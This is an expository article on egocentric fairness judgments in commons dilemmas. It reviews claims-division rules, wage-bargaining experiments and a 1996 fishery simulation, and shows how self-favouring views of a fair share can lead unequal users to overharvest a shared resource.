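# Egocentric fairness judgments and overuse of shared resources by unequal users

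## How unequal claims to a shared resource make a fair share ambiguous

An egocentric fairness judgment is a judgment of what is fair that favours the person making it. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the late 1970s. They matter for shared resources because a fishery, a pasture or an aquifer can supply only so much. If several users each believe they are entitled to a generous share, the shares can add up to more than the resource can supply, and users who all mean to be fair can exhaust it together. It is harder to tell how much real overuse happens this way, because people also overuse shared resources for other reasons. Since 2024, researchers have put language models, AI programs that produce text, in place of human users, and the same question applies to them.

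### Commons dilemmas

A commons dilemma, or resource dilemma, is a situation in which each user gains by taking more from a shared resource but all lose if everyone does. It is a type of social dilemma. Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002), in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*, define social dilemmas by three properties: taking more always benefits the taker, whatever the others do; it always harms the others; and the total harm to the others exceeds the taker's gain. Commons dilemmas differ from other social dilemmas in that the resource itself may run out.

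In *Social Dilemmas*, Dawes (1980) gave a numerical example based on the shared pasture that the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. Ten herders each graze one 1,000-pound bull. When one herder adds a second, making eleven, the grass supports only 9,900 pounds of cattle, or 900 pounds per animal. That herder now owns 1,800 pounds instead of 1,000, a gain of 800, while the other nine lose 100 pounds each, 900 in all.

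Suppose that each additional bull reduces the total weight of cattle on the pasture by another 100 pounds. When nine of the ten herders have added a second bull, the tenth has one bull weighing about 479 pounds. Adding a second would leave the tenth herder with two bulls of 450 pounds each, which is still a gain. But once all ten have added a second bull, each owns 900 pounds of cattle, less than at the start.

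Dawes used a two-part definition in which each person does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. This definition avoids weighing one person's gain against another's loss, which is awkward when, for example, the gain is a driver's convenience and the loss is a cyclist's clean air. The comparison is easier in a fishery, where both are measured in tons of fish, although a ton may matter more to one crew than to another.

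Many shared resources renew themselves. The sustainable total is the largest combined harvest that the resource can replace before the next one, and overharvesting means taking more than that. For example, if a fishing ground starts with 5,000 tons of fish, the most it can hold, and whatever the boats leave behind doubles before the next season, the sustainable total is 2,500 tons a season, because the 2,500 tons left behind grow back to 5,000.

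### Equal users and unequal users

Even when users know how much of a resource they can sustainably take in total, they must still decide how to divide it. When the users are interchangeable, most people settle on an equal split. De Kwaadsteniet (2007), in *Uncertainty in social dilemmas*, repeats the psychologist David Messick's three reasons for its appeal: an equal split takes little thought, it gives people one clear number they can converge on without talking, and it is easy to defend to the rest of the group. To test the third reason, de Kwaadsteniet asked 39 students at Leiden to imagine five people drawing on a pool of coins, all of whom would get nothing if their requests together exceeded the pool. When the pool held exactly 500 coins, students rated their ability to justify taking an equal share of 100 at 6.3 on a seven-point scale. The ratings were lower both for taking less (5.4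 for 50 coins) and for taking more (2.9 for 150 coins).

People also tend to favor equal splits when bargaining over money. In a control experiment in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2004), 24 people negotiated in pairs over a sum to which neither had a prior claim, and every agreement was an equal split.

The rule depends on everyone seeing the same situation. Users need to know the size of the resource and the number of people sharing it, and when de Kwaadsteniet told other students only that the pool held somewhere between 100 and 900 coins, the rating for taking 100 fell to 4.5 and taking 50 became the easiest choice to defend. Users also need to accept that they are alike. An asymmetric dilemma is a commons dilemma in which they are not, and they can differ in many ways:

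- Past use. A fleet that has worked a bay for decades may expect to keep its usual part of the catch, while newcomers have no record to cite.
- Need. One village may live off the fishery while another has other income.
- Access. Upstream farmers reach the water first, a position that *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* recreated with villagers in Colombia and Thailand.
- Power. Some users have more say over the division, or can form a coalition that shuts others out.
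- Payoff. The same conserved stock may be worth more to one user than to another.
- Responsibility for the damage. Some users may have caused most of the decline that now forces everyone to cut back.

Experimenters can vary these differences separately. In *Coordination Rules in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, Van Dijk and Wilke (1995) had groups of four draw points from a common source, with a bonus if they left more than 120 points in it. In some groups, members differed in access, and two could take twice as many points as the other two. In others, members differed in payoff. All four could take the same amount, but two would get 33 percent of the bonus each and the other two 17 percent each.

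Outside the laboratory, users differ in several ways at once, and one fact can support opposite conclusions. A fleet's long record of heavy fishing is a reason to give it a large quota if past use creates an entitlement, but a small one if past use created the shortage. Countries face the same problem with their past emissions when they divide the carbon dioxide that the world can still emit. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) argued in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* that ambiguity about contributions and entitlements is dangerous because it gives a dispute several plausible fair settlements, and each side can come to believe in the one that suits it.

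### Four fishing groups and three rules

Economists study the division of too little among unequal claimants under the name of claims problems. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, surveys the field and traces its main rules to Aristotle and to the twelfth-century philosopher and jurist Maimonides. A rule has to hand out exactly the amount available, and no claimant may receive less than nothing or more than they claimed. Three rules are central:

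- Under equal division, everyone receives the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim. A person who claims *c* receives the smaller of *c* and λ.
- Under proportional division, everyone receives the same percentage of their claim. A person who claims *c* receives λ*c*.
- Under equal-loss division, everyone gives up the same amount, except that nobody goes below zero. A person who claims *c* receives the larger of *c* − λ and 0.

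Each rule has its own value of λ, which is the same for every claimant and makes the awards add up to the amount available. All three are therefore rules of equality, but, as Gächter and Riedl point out, they equalise different things: awards, ratios of award to claim, or losses.

Wade-Benzoni, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (1996) simulated a fish stock with unequal users in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness in Asymmetric, Environmental Social Dilemmas*. In an invented case of this kind, four fishing groups claim 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 tons. Their claims total 5,000 tons, but the sustainable total is 2,500.

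An equal four-way split would give each group 625 tons, more than the smallest group claims. Equal division therefore gives that group its full 500 tons and splits the remaining 2,000 among the other three, about 667 each. Proportional division gives each group half its claim, because half the total claimed is available. Equal-loss division splits the 2,500-ton shortfall instead. A quarter of that is 625 tons, again more than the smallest group's claim, so that group gets nothing and the other three each get about 667 tons less than they claimed.

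| Group's claim (tons) | Equal division | Proportional division | Equal-loss division | Best result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 667 | 1,000 | 1,333 | 1,333 |
| 1,500 | 667 | 750 | 833 | 833 |
| 1,000 | 667 | 500 | 333 | 667 |
| 500 | 500 | 250 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 3,333 |

The two larger groups do best under equal-loss division and the two smaller ones under equal division. If each group takes the share its favourite rule gives it, together they take about 3,333 tons, a third more than the sustainable total. The imaginary stock, which doubles each season, would fall to 1,667 tons after the first year's catch and grow back to 3,333. The same catch in the second year would leave no fish. Every group could cite a recognised rule for what it took. Had the four claims been equal, all three rules would have given each group 625 tons, and the combined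 catch would have matched the sustainable total.

The groups also have more options than the three columns. Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, describe a family of compromises in which everyone first receives a fixed minimum, capped at their claim, and the rest is divided in proportion to what each still claims. They note that fishery quotas often follow this pattern, with a survival allocation first and further quantities based on capacity or past production. In the example, a minimum of 250 tons would give the four groups about 906, 719, 531 and 344 tons. Changing the minimum can move the result anywhere between proportional and equal division, so the groups could agree on the principle and still argue over the size of the minimum.

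There is some merit to the objection that proportional division is the natural answer and that a group favoring another rule is merely being opportunistic. Gächter and Riedl described a shrinking budget to people with no stake in it and asked them to rank four rules, the three above and a plain equal split. Proportional division came first for 19 of 29 respondents when the two claims were very unequal and for 27 of 31 when they were closer together. The example also happens to strengthen the case for proportional division, because exactly half of the claimed amount is available. Any rule that treats gains and losses symmetrically must then give each claimant half their claim, as proportional division does. Thomson lists several such rules, including one derived from the Talmud.

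But people agree less when they must name amounts. Gächter and Riedl gave 59 other students in Vienna the same kind of story and asked what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. A budget of 2,490 units had fallen to 2,050, and the better performer had previously received either 1,640 or 1,980 units. The answers varied more when the claims were more unequal, with a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points of the budget compared with 6.5. When pairs of students bargained for real money, after earning their claims in a quiz, the better performer got only 57 to 59 percent on average, well below the 65 to 75 percent that the neutral judges had thought fair. Views of fairness also depend on the setting. Thomson reports a study by Bosmans and Schokkaert in which people leaned toward proportional division for investors in a bankrupt firm and toward more equal amounts for pensioners whose promised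 pensions could not be paid. A fishery has features of both cases, since a quota can be a return on investment or a livelihood.

### Four causes of overuse

Suppose an observer knows only that the four groups caught a total of 3,333 tons. At least four explanations fit that total, and they require different remedies.

The groups may have made biased fairness judgments. To show this, a researcher has to ask each group what it considers fair, separately from measuring its catch, and compare the answers. Disagreement alone is not enough, because the Vienna students disagreed with nothing at stake. If people's opinions about the right rule were unrelated to their own position, the differences would tend to cancel out. Some large claimants would favour equal division and some small ones equal-loss division, both against their own interest, and over many cases the amounts that users named for themselves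 would add up, on average, to the sustainable total. If those amounts persistently exceed that total, users' fairness judgments are biased in their own favour.

People may take more than they think is fair out of self-interest. A group may accept that 1,000 tons is its fair share and still take 1,333 because the extra fish are worth money. This gap between the share people call fair and the amount they take can appear even among identical users, who have no ambiguity to exploit. Psychologists often measure self-interest beforehand by having people divide points between themselves and a stranger. Kopelman and colleagues report that people who favour themselves in such tasks consistently harvest more in resource dilemmas than those who seek good joint outcomes. Someone who wants to justify a large catch may also come to see it as fair, so even an honest answer about fairness can be influenced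 by self-interest.

A group may also take too much because it expects other groups to. A crew that believes the rest of the fleet will strip the bay has little reason to leave fish for next year, even if it thinks its own fair share is modest. Dawes concluded from the early experiments that people cooperate only if they have some reason to believe that others will not defect. Researchers can ask people what they expect before each harvest, or change those expectations by letting people talk. Discussion is among the most reliable ways to raise cooperation, and Kopelman and colleagues describe an experiment by Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland which suggested that it works through the promises people make. But discussion can also help people agree on how to divide the resource, so its success does not show whether the overuse came from expectations about others or from disagreement over fair shares.

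Finally, users may misjudge how much use the resource can sustain. The clearest test is to study people who have the resource to themselves. Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, gave 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, sole control of a simulated fish stock. They still built 60 percent too much fishing capacity on average and kept the stock 15 percent below its best level. *Social Dilemmas are Only Part of the Story to Explain Overharvesting* (2016) compared people harvesting alone with pairs who shared a resource twice the size. Most of those harvesting alone were far from the best strategy, partly because they understood the instructions poorly. Sharing made overharvesting worse, especially among participants who were both selfish and confused.

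That last result is a reason not to assign each case of overuse to a single cause. Kopelman and colleagues review experiments in which people who did not know the size of the pool overestimated it, asked for more and expected others to ask for more too. They suggest that people may also use an unclear limit as an excuse for greed. De Kwaadsteniet found some support for this. When the size of the pool was uncertain, people with a selfish orientation raised their harvests, but people with a cooperative orientation did not.

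## Self-favouring fairness judgments before they were applied to shared resources, 1979 to 1995

The idea that people judge fairness in their own favour came from research on pay and wage bargaining. Psychologists who studied resource dilemmas worked separately, mostly with games in which unequal players drew points from a pool. They wanted to know how the players coordinated, and seldom asked them what they thought was fair.

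### Fair pay and remembered contributions

Messick and Sentis were the first to study the bias explicitly, in a 1979 questionnaire. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) report its main figures. Respondents imagined that they and another person had worked at the same task, one for 10 hours and the other for 7. If the other person had received $25 for working 7 hours, respondents thought they themselves should get $35.24 on average for working 10. If respondents had received $25 for working 7 hours, they thought the other person should get $30.29 for working 10. They therefore valued the three extra hours at about $10 when they had worked them and about $5 when the other person had.

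Equal hourly pay would have given the longer worker $35.71, and equal total pay would have given $25. Respondents' average figure for themselves was close to equal hourly pay, while their average for the other person was about halfway between the two standards. This bias could appear even if everyone applied a reasonable standard. The averages would arise if nearly everyone chose equal hourly pay for themselves but only half chose it for the other person, with the rest choosing equal total pay.

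Respondents had no money at stake, but Van Avermaet had already run a version with real money in 1974, which Thompson and Loewenstein also describe. Participants spent 45 or 90 minutes on a questionnaire, completed three or six sections, and learned how long another participant had worked and how much that person had finished. The experimenter then gave them $7 in change and an envelope addressed to the other person, and asked them to take their share and send the rest.

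Those who were ahead on both time and sections kept $4.68, almost exactly the two-thirds that proportional division would give them. Those who were behind on both kept $3.33, just under half, although a proportional share would have been $2.33. When one person had worked longer and the other had finished more sections, the first kept $3.78 and the second $4.18. In either pairing, the two amounts add up to about $8, although only $7 was available. But as Thompson and Loewenstein point out, the experimenter did not ask for a *fair* share, so some of the excess may have been ordinary self-interest.

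Also in 1979, in *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, Ross and Sicoly studied how people judge their own part in joint work, such as when two researchers must decide who contributed more and should be first author. When husbands and wives estimated their own contributions to household tasks, the two estimates generally added up to more than 100 percent. Seminar participants rated their own participation higher than others rated it. People also claimed too much responsibility for unwelcome events such as marital arguments, which vanity cannot easily explain. Ross and Sicoly favoured the explanation that people recall their own actions more easily than other people's.

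Thompson and Loewenstein combined the two findings. If people think rewards should match contributions and overestimate their own contributions, they will also overestimate the reward they deserve.

### A simulated wage dispute

Thompson and Loewenstein tested whether this bias has consequences. In their first experiment, 42 business students formed 21 pairs and negotiated a wage, one student for the union and one for the management of a small steel fabrication firm. Both read the same five-page case. They could not talk, but exchanged written offers on each "day". If the union's demand fell below management's offer, the wage became the midpoint. After two days without agreement, a strike began, which cost both sides more with each day. After 20 days of strike, management's last offer took effect.

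Before bargaining, each student privately wrote down a fair wage "from the vantage point of a neutral third party". Students had no incentive to slant this answer, because their course grades depended only on how well they did against others in the same role. Union negotiators named $10.61 on average and management negotiators $10.46.

Each dollar on the wage was worth $4 million to the union and cost management $5 million, so the average gap of 15 cents amounted to $600,000 for the union and $750,000 for management. The average strike lasted 7.4 days. Under the experiment's cost formulas, a seven-day strike cost the union $595,000 and management $1,435,000. Conceding the entire gap would have cost management about half as much as such a strike.

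Pairs that disagreed more about fairness had longer strikes. The fitted equation was

strike days = 5.4 + 13.6 × (union's fair wage − management's fair wage, in dollars).

An average gap of 15 cents therefore goes with about two extra days of strike. The equation also predicts a strike of more than five days for a pair with no disagreement, and differences in the gap accounted for only 24 percent of the variation in strike length between pairs. Most of the striking had other causes, such as hard bargaining for a better grade. Students named their fair wages before negotiating, so a long strike could not have influenced them, but a stubborn negotiator might both name an extreme wage and refuse to move from it.

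The second experiment placed 180 participants in a dispute between a teachers' union and a board of education over salaries, which could range from $24,000 to $26,000. Both sides could see how every settlement and strike day would affect each of them, and took a short quiz to check their understanding. Some pairs also read background information about the district. Low past raises and larger classes supported the teachers' side, for example, while free day care and tuition payments supported the board's. A separate group of 28 readers had judged this material to be balanced.

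Only four pairs avoided a strike. Among people who gave their view before bargaining, teachers thought $25,250 was fair and board members $24,895, a gap of about $355. The gap was $170 among those who gave their view afterwards. Bargaining may have brought the two sides' views closer, or people may have adjusted their idea of fairness to fit the deal they got. The judgments predicted strike length only when people made them before bargaining, with a correlation of 0.50 compared with 0.07 for judgments made afterwards. The higher correlation corresponds to 25 percent of the variation, close to the result of the first experiment.

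Balanced background information made pairs less likely to agree on the obvious midpoint of $25,000. Without it, 43 percent of pairs settled at exactly that figure, compared with 22 percent of pairs who had it. The information also raised the salary that teachers considered fair from $25,122 to $25,273, but did not significantly change the board's view of a fair salary.

Unequal strike costs had a less consistent effect. Thompson and Loewenstein expected the two sides to agree most when their costs were equal, since a simple split is then most obvious. The gap between the salaries they judged fair was $217 with equal costs, $404 when the board's costs were 50 percent higher, and $164 when the teachers' costs were 50 percent higher. According to the paper's abstract, asymmetric costs made the bias worse, but this happened in only one of the two asymmetric conditions. Neither unequal costs nor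 background information directly lengthened strikes, so the evidence that complexity causes costly conflict is indirect. Background information widened disagreement on the teachers' side, and pairs that disagreed more took longer to settle.

### Finding a principle or forgetting the facts

The bias has two main explanations. One is that people start with the outcome they prefer and then find a principle that supports it. Messick and Sentis suggested something close to this when they observed that people who put in less effort tend to favour equal rewards, while those who put in more tend to favour rewards in proportion to effort. The other is that people sincerely try to work out what is fair but are more likely to notice, remember or give weight to facts that favour them.

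Thompson and Loewenstein illustrate biased noticing with a 1954 study by Hastorf and Cantril, who showed students from Princeton and Dartmouth a film of a rough football game between their teams. Princeton students counted more than twice as many infractions by Dartmouth as by their own side. Dartmouth students counted about the same number for each team.

Thompson and Loewenstein checked for biased memory with a surprise recall test for the negotiators who had read the background information. On average, they remembered 4.18 facts supporting their own side and 3.52 supporting the other. Board members who remembered more of the board's case also thought a lower salary was fair. The corresponding tendency among teachers was weaker and could have been due to chance. Negotiators rated the recalled facts that supported the other side as just as important as those that supported their own. This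 counts against biased weighting, although they might have dismissed opposing facts while reading and so never recalled them. Because the test came after the bargaining, selective memory could as easily have been a result of defending a position for 20 days as a cause of it.

The two explanations differ most clearly when the facts are unambiguous. If the bias comes from memory, it should disappear when the relevant facts are few and easy to see. If people choose principles to suit themselves, clear facts will not remove the bias as long as more than one respectable principle applies. Biased weighting is an intermediate case because it requires at least two facts that support different conclusions.

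On this test, Messick and Sentis's questionnaire favours the search for a principle. Respondents had only the hours and the $25 to consider, so they had nothing to forget, yet their answers still shifted with their role. No weighting of time and sections would entitle Van Avermaet's participants who were behind on both to nearly half the money, but the principle of equal division would. A 1982 bargaining experiment by Roth and Murnighan, also reviewed by Thompson and Loewenstein, is a third case. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each carrying a 1 percent chance of winning a prize of $20 for one player or $5 for the other. When both knew the prizes, the $20 player argued for 50 tickets each, and the $5 player argued for 80 tickets, which would equalise their expected winnings. These pairs failed to reach agreement more often than pairs in which the $5 player did not know both prizes.

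Under both explanations, the bias should vanish when the facts are clear and only one principle applies. Identical users sharing a pool of known size come closest to this. *Social dilemmas as strong versus weak situations* (de Kwaadsteniet, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) found that selfish and cooperative people alike based their harvests from such a pool on an equal split. People can still take more than an equal share without believing it fair. In a later experiment by de Kwaadsteniet, students whose equal share was 100 coins took 121 on average when they answered to nobody, and 102 when they expected to justify their choice to the group.

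The two explanations imply different remedies. Showing negotiators the other side's case again should help if they have forgotten it, but if they are choosing among principles, more information may only give them more principles to choose from. Thompson and Loewenstein suggested asking negotiators to argue why a settlement that favours the other side might be fair, but did not test this. They also accepted that their experiments could not rule out a motivational cause.

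### Unequal players and an uncertain pool

Players in a typical resource experiment cannot talk, so unlike Roth and Murnighan's players, they cannot argue for the rule that suits them and have to guess which rule the others will follow. In *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players* (1990), Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman had groups play 30 separate rounds of such a game. In each round, players privately requested points from a pool. They knew only its possible range of sizes, and they received their requests only if the pool could cover everyone's. To make the players unequal, the experimenters exchanged each player's points for money at a different rate.

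Suppose two players share 300 points, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. Dividing the points equally would give them 150 each, worth $3.00 and $1.50. Dividing the money equally would give them 100 and 200 points, worth $2.00 each. If each player follows the rule that pays them more, they request 150 and 200 points. The total exceeds 300, so they receive nothing.

Budescu and colleagues found that players with higher exchange rates requested fewer points, and that players expected this of one another. The researchers interpreted the pattern as an attempt to equalise earnings.

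Players who wanted only to maximise their expected money would have ignored the exchange rate. *Equilibrium solutions for resource dilemmas* derives the Nash equilibrium of this type of game, a set of requests at which no player could gain by changing only their own. Suppose *n* players care only about expected earnings, and the pool is equally likely to have any size from *a* to *b*. If requests total *R*, somewhere in that range, the chance that the pool covers them is (*b* − *R*)/(*b* − *a*). A player who requests *r* can expect *r*(*b* − *R*)/(*b* − *a*), which is largest when *r* = *b* − *R*. Since *R* is the same for everyone, all players request the same amount, *b*/(*n* + 1). The exchange rate multiplies all of a player's possible payoffs by the same factor, so it does not change this amount.

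Rising requests are not necessarily a sign of biased fairness judgments, because under the formula a wider range of possible pool sizes raises *b*, and with it the self-interested request, even if the average size stays the same. If five players share a pool of between 100 and 900 coins, the formula predicts that each will request 150, for a total of 750, although the average pool holds 500. With the same kind of pool, de Kwaadsteniet's students took 157 coins each when they did not have to justify themselves and 106 when they did.

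Players with higher exchange rates requested fewer points, but their requests could still have been biased in their own favour. In the two-player example, a high-rate player who requests 130 points is asking for less than an equal share of the points, but 30 more than the amount that would equalise earnings.

Players can also differ in when they make their requests. Kopelman and colleagues review experiments in which people made requests in a fixed order and could see how much was left. The first player tended to take the most, and later players took less. In a variation, players knew their position but not what earlier players had taken, so the first player could not force the others to adapt. Later players still requested somewhat less, although the decline was smaller than when earlier requests were visible. Some later players therefore seem to have accepted a convention that put them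 at a disadvantage.

### Giving points and taking them

Van Dijk and Wilke compared taking from a common source with giving to a public good, a benefit that a group provides through its members' contributions. Some groups could earn a bonus by leaving enough points in the source, and others by contributing more than 120 points of their own. In the contributing groups too, some members could give twice as much as others.

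An example with invented numbers shows how the two tasks correspond. In the giving version, two members have 100 points each and two have 50, and together they must give up 120 and keep 180. In the taking version, the source holds 300 points, two members may take up to 100 each and two up to 50, and the group must leave 120. The points a member keeps in the giving version correspond to the points that member takes in the taking version.

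| Rule | Each better-placed member | Each worse-placed member |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-loss division | gives 30, keeps 70 | gives 30, keeps 20 |
| Proportional division | gives 40, keeps 60 | gives 20, keeps 30 |
| Equal division | gives 55, keeps 45 | gives 5, keeps 45 |

If members had favoured the rule that suited their position, each better-placed member would have tried to keep 70 points and each worse-placed member 45. In the giving version, the group would then have contributed only 70 points, well short of 120. In the taking version, it would have tried to take 230 points when only 180 were available.

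Van Dijk and Wilke found no such split. People who gave points tended to give in proportion to what they had. In a further experiment, where members would receive unequal shares of the bonus, they gave in proportion to their shares. People who took points tended to choose amounts that reduced the differences in final outcomes. So in both tasks, better-placed members tended not to follow the rule that would have earned them the most.

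Other public-good experiments had similar results. In *Asymmetry of Wealth and Public Good Provision* (1994), Van Dijk and Wilke found that groups with unequal wealth used their contributions to redistribute it, although better-off members could have insisted on equal payments. In *Incremental contribution in step-level public goods games with asymmetric players*, members with different endowments contributed the same proportion of them. The unequal groups in that study still provided the public good less often than equal groups, so inequality can make cooperation harder even when members appear to follow the same rule.

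These results count strongly against the idea that unequal positions automatically produce self-favouring rules, though perhaps less so for harvesting than for giving. In giving tasks, people start with points of their own, and contributing according to one's means is a familiar standard from taxes and charity. If nearly everyone accepts that standard, the better-off have no equally respectable alternative. In harvesting tasks, people start with nothing, and users of a real resource can base their claims on past catches, need or investment. Psychologists have also tried to explain differences between the two tasks by arguing that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, but that theory has not consistently predicted behaviour in social dilemmas.

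But the taking version of Van Dijk and Wilke's game had no past catches, debts or livelihoods either. Its players differed only in numbers the experimenters had assigned, and they too moved towards equal outcomes. A difference in points alone may give people too little to base a self-serving argument on, much as teachers without background information named a lower fair salary than teachers with it.

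The experiments also measured what people gave or took. A member who privately thought 30 points was a fair contribution might still give 40, because the whole group would lose its bonus if contributions fell short of the threshold. The threshold gave people a reason to be cautious in both tasks, so their choices in either task could hide a biased fairness judgment.

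## The 1996 fishery experiment

Wade-Benzoni, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman studied how harvests depend on egocentric fairness judgments, expectations about other people's harvests, and communication. In their experiment, published in *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*, business students represented fishing associations, said what harvest would be fair for each association, and decided how much to take. Unlike Van Dijk and Wilke, the researchers gave their players past catches and asked them what was fair.

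### Four associations and one shark population

The exercise drew on real disputes in the fishing industry. Kopelman, Hardin and colleagues used it again with managers and described its rules in *Cooperation in Multicultural Negotiations* (2016). Several associations are catching coastal sharks faster than they can reproduce. The associations' representatives share the goal of reducing the catch, but each must also maximize their own association's profit. That profit depends on the association's own harvest and on the combined harvest, and all the representatives know one another's profit formulas.

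The 1996 version had four roles, ranging from a large commercial association to recreational fishing, each with its own range of possible harvests. The sustainable total was 2,500 tons. The 180 students worked in groups of four. There were 31 asymmetric groups (124 students), in which members had different roles, and 14 symmetric groups (56 students), in which all members were in the same position.

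Kopelman and colleagues describe the commercial association as the more powerful party because it has a larger share of the current catch and its profits depend less on the sharks. These facts can support opposing arguments about fairness. A commercial representative can argue that the association with the largest catch should keep the largest quota, while a recreational representative can reply that the association least dependent on the sharks would be hurt least by cutting back.

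Each group had 30 minutes to discuss the problem. Members could propose any division, but they could not make binding commitments, so anyone could still take more afterwards than they had agreed to. The researchers collected fairness judgments, expectations about the other associations' harvests, and harvest decisions. Some asymmetric groups gave their fairness judgments before the discussion. Others gave them only afterwards, so they had no earlier written figure that they might stick to in order to appear consistent.

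Participants choose a harvest for the coming year only. The exercise can therefore measure overharvesting but not the collapse of a stock, and nobody can respond to a greedy participant by taking more the following year.

### Measuring how far fair shares overlap

Wade-Benzoni and colleagues used a group egocentrism index to measure how much the members' ideas of fairness conflicted. If a member thinks that *f* tons would be fair for its own association and *F* tons for all four together, it assigns itself a share of *f*/*F*. The index is the sum of these shares over all members. The members' claims are compatible if the index is 1 and overlap if it is higher. With four members, the index could reach 4 if each thought it fair to take everything.

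The table gives an invented group. Each row contains one member's view of a fair division.

| Who is judging | Trawlers | Inshore boats | Charter boats | Anglers | Fair total (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trawlers | 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 3,000 |
| Inshore boats | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% | 2,500 |
| Charter boats | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 2,000 |
| Anglers | 40% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 2,500 |

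The trawlers assign themselves 50 percent, the inshore boats 35, the charter boats 20 and the anglers 15. These shares add up to 120 percent, so the index is 1.20.

The index also determines how much more members assign to themselves, on average, than other members assign to them. In a group of *n* members with an index of *E*, the average member claims a share of *E*/*n*. Together the members leave *n* − *E* for one another, spread over *n*(*n* − 1) judgments. Subtracting the average of those judgments from *E*/*n* gives

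average gap = (*E* − 1)/(*n* − 1).

For the invented group, this is 0.20/3, or 6.7 percentage points. The individual gaps range from about 3 points for the anglers to 10 points for the trawlers, who claim 50 percent when everyone else would give them 40.

Members can disagree about fairness without being biased, and the index allows for this. Suppose a fraction *q* of the people in every role favour proportional division and the rest favour an equal split. In a group of *n* members, someone whose proportional share is *p* will then claim *qp* + (1 − *q*)/*n* on average. The proportional shares add up to 1, so the members' average claims add up to *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1.

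A single group can still score well above or below 1 by chance. If the proportional shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and each member picks a rule by tossing a coin, the index can range from 0.80 to 1.20. The average over 15 such groups would typically be within about 0.03 of 1. A clearly higher average means people's views of fairness depend on their own position.

The index uses only shares, so it does not measure how large a harvest members consider fair. If everyone in the invented group doubled all their figures, the index would stay at 1.20, but the amounts they thought fair for themselves would total 6,300 tons instead of 3,150. Four members who agreed perfectly on the shares but considered a total of 3,500 tons acceptable would have an index of exactly 1, and would overfish by 1,000 tons while believing they were acting fairly. Conversely, a group with an index of 1.20 whose members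 all considered 2,000 tons a fair total would claim only 2,400 tons, which is sustainable. An index above 1 therefore leads to overharvesting only if the total that members consider fair is also close to or above the sustainable total.

### The bias appeared in both kinds of group

Before discussion, the index was 1.23 in asymmetric groups and 1.14 in symmetric ones. After discussion, it was 1.09 in asymmetric groups that had not given their judgments beforehand. The other columns in this table are calculated from the index. The last column shows how many tons the members would claim altogether if each applied its share to the sustainable total.

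| Groups | Index | Average share for oneself | Average share from each other member | Claims on 2,500 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric, before discussion | 1.23 | 30.8% | 23.1% | 3,075 |
| Symmetric, before discussion | 1.14 | 28.5% | 23.8% | 2,850 |
| Asymmetric, after discussion only | 1.09 | 27.3% | 24.3% | 2,725 |

Unequal users showed a moderate bias. Before discussion, members thought they should get about 8 percentage points more of the harvest than the other members would have given them.

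The result for symmetric groups is more surprising, because an equal split gives each of four identical users 25 percent and no other rule is as easy to defend. Members of these groups judged 28.5 percent fair for themselves on average. This put their index at 1.14, an excess of 0.14 that unequal positions cannot explain. It is more than half the excess of 0.23 found in asymmetric groups.

Neither explanation in the earlier literature fits this result very well. Identical users do not differ in past use or need, so they cannot use such differences to choose a principle that favors them, and they have few facts about themselves to remember selectively. The students were representatives with instructions to earn a profit, and they were about to face three others with the same instructions. When asked for a fair share, they may have written down an opening demand instead. If so, part of the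 index in the asymmetric groups also reflects ordinary self-interest, and only the additional 0.09 could come from ambiguity about what is fair.

### Harvests exceeded the claims

Asymmetric groups harvested 3,436 tons on average, 37 percent above the sustainable total, while symmetric groups harvested 2,614 tons, less than 5 percent above it.

Overlapping claims can explain only part of the difference in harvest between asymmetric and symmetric groups. If everyone had considered 2,500 tons a fair total and taken exactly the share they considered fair, asymmetric groups, with an index of 1.23, would have harvested 225 tons more than symmetric groups, with an index of 1.14. That is little more than a quarter of the actual difference. On the same assumption, asymmetric groups would have harvested 3,075 tons at their index before discussion and 2,725 tons at their lower index after it. Their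 actual harvest was well above both figures. Symmetric groups harvested less than the 2,850 tons their index implied.

The rest may have arisen because members of asymmetric groups thought a total above 2,500 tons was fair. For an index of 1.23 to be consistent with a harvest of 3,436 tons, their fair totals would have had to average about 2,800 tons. The corresponding figure for symmetric groups is about 2,300 tons. Members of asymmetric groups may instead have taken more than they themselves considered fair. The index cannot distinguish between these explanations because it leaves out the totals, but comparing each person's harvest directly with the number of tons they called fair could.

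Harvests also varied by role. The large commercial association took the most, as expected from its size. The two smallest associations took less than their proportional shares of the sustainable total, so by that standard they did not overuse the resource. Groups exceeded the sustainable total by an average of 936 tons, so the two larger associations must together have exceeded their proportional shares by more than that on average.

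A small association that favoured equal division could have claimed more than its proportional share, as it would have done in the earlier four-claimant example by choosing the most favourable rule. The harvests therefore do not fit the simple idea that every user picks the rule that gives it the most and acts on it. The small associations may have accepted proportional division, or wanted more but held back because the stock was in danger. Their harvest ranges may also have limited how much they took.

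### Fairness judgments, expectations and harvests

Wade-Benzoni and colleagues attributed the overharvesting mainly to ambiguity about what is fair, which lets people feel entitled to a harvest that is too large for the group. They also expected people to take more if they thought others would.

The first explanation implies that people with more egocentric fairness judgments should take more. They did, both across all participants in the asymmetric groups and within three of the four roles. The results within roles are more informative because everyone in a role had the same harvest range, profit formula and case to read. Large and small associations had different harvest ranges, so a pattern across all participants might only reflect differences between roles.

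The large commercial association was the exception. It took more than any other association, but its representatives' harvests did not depend detectably on how egocentric they were. Egocentrism did predict harvests in the two smallest associations, which on average took less than a proportional share and so were not responsible for the excess.

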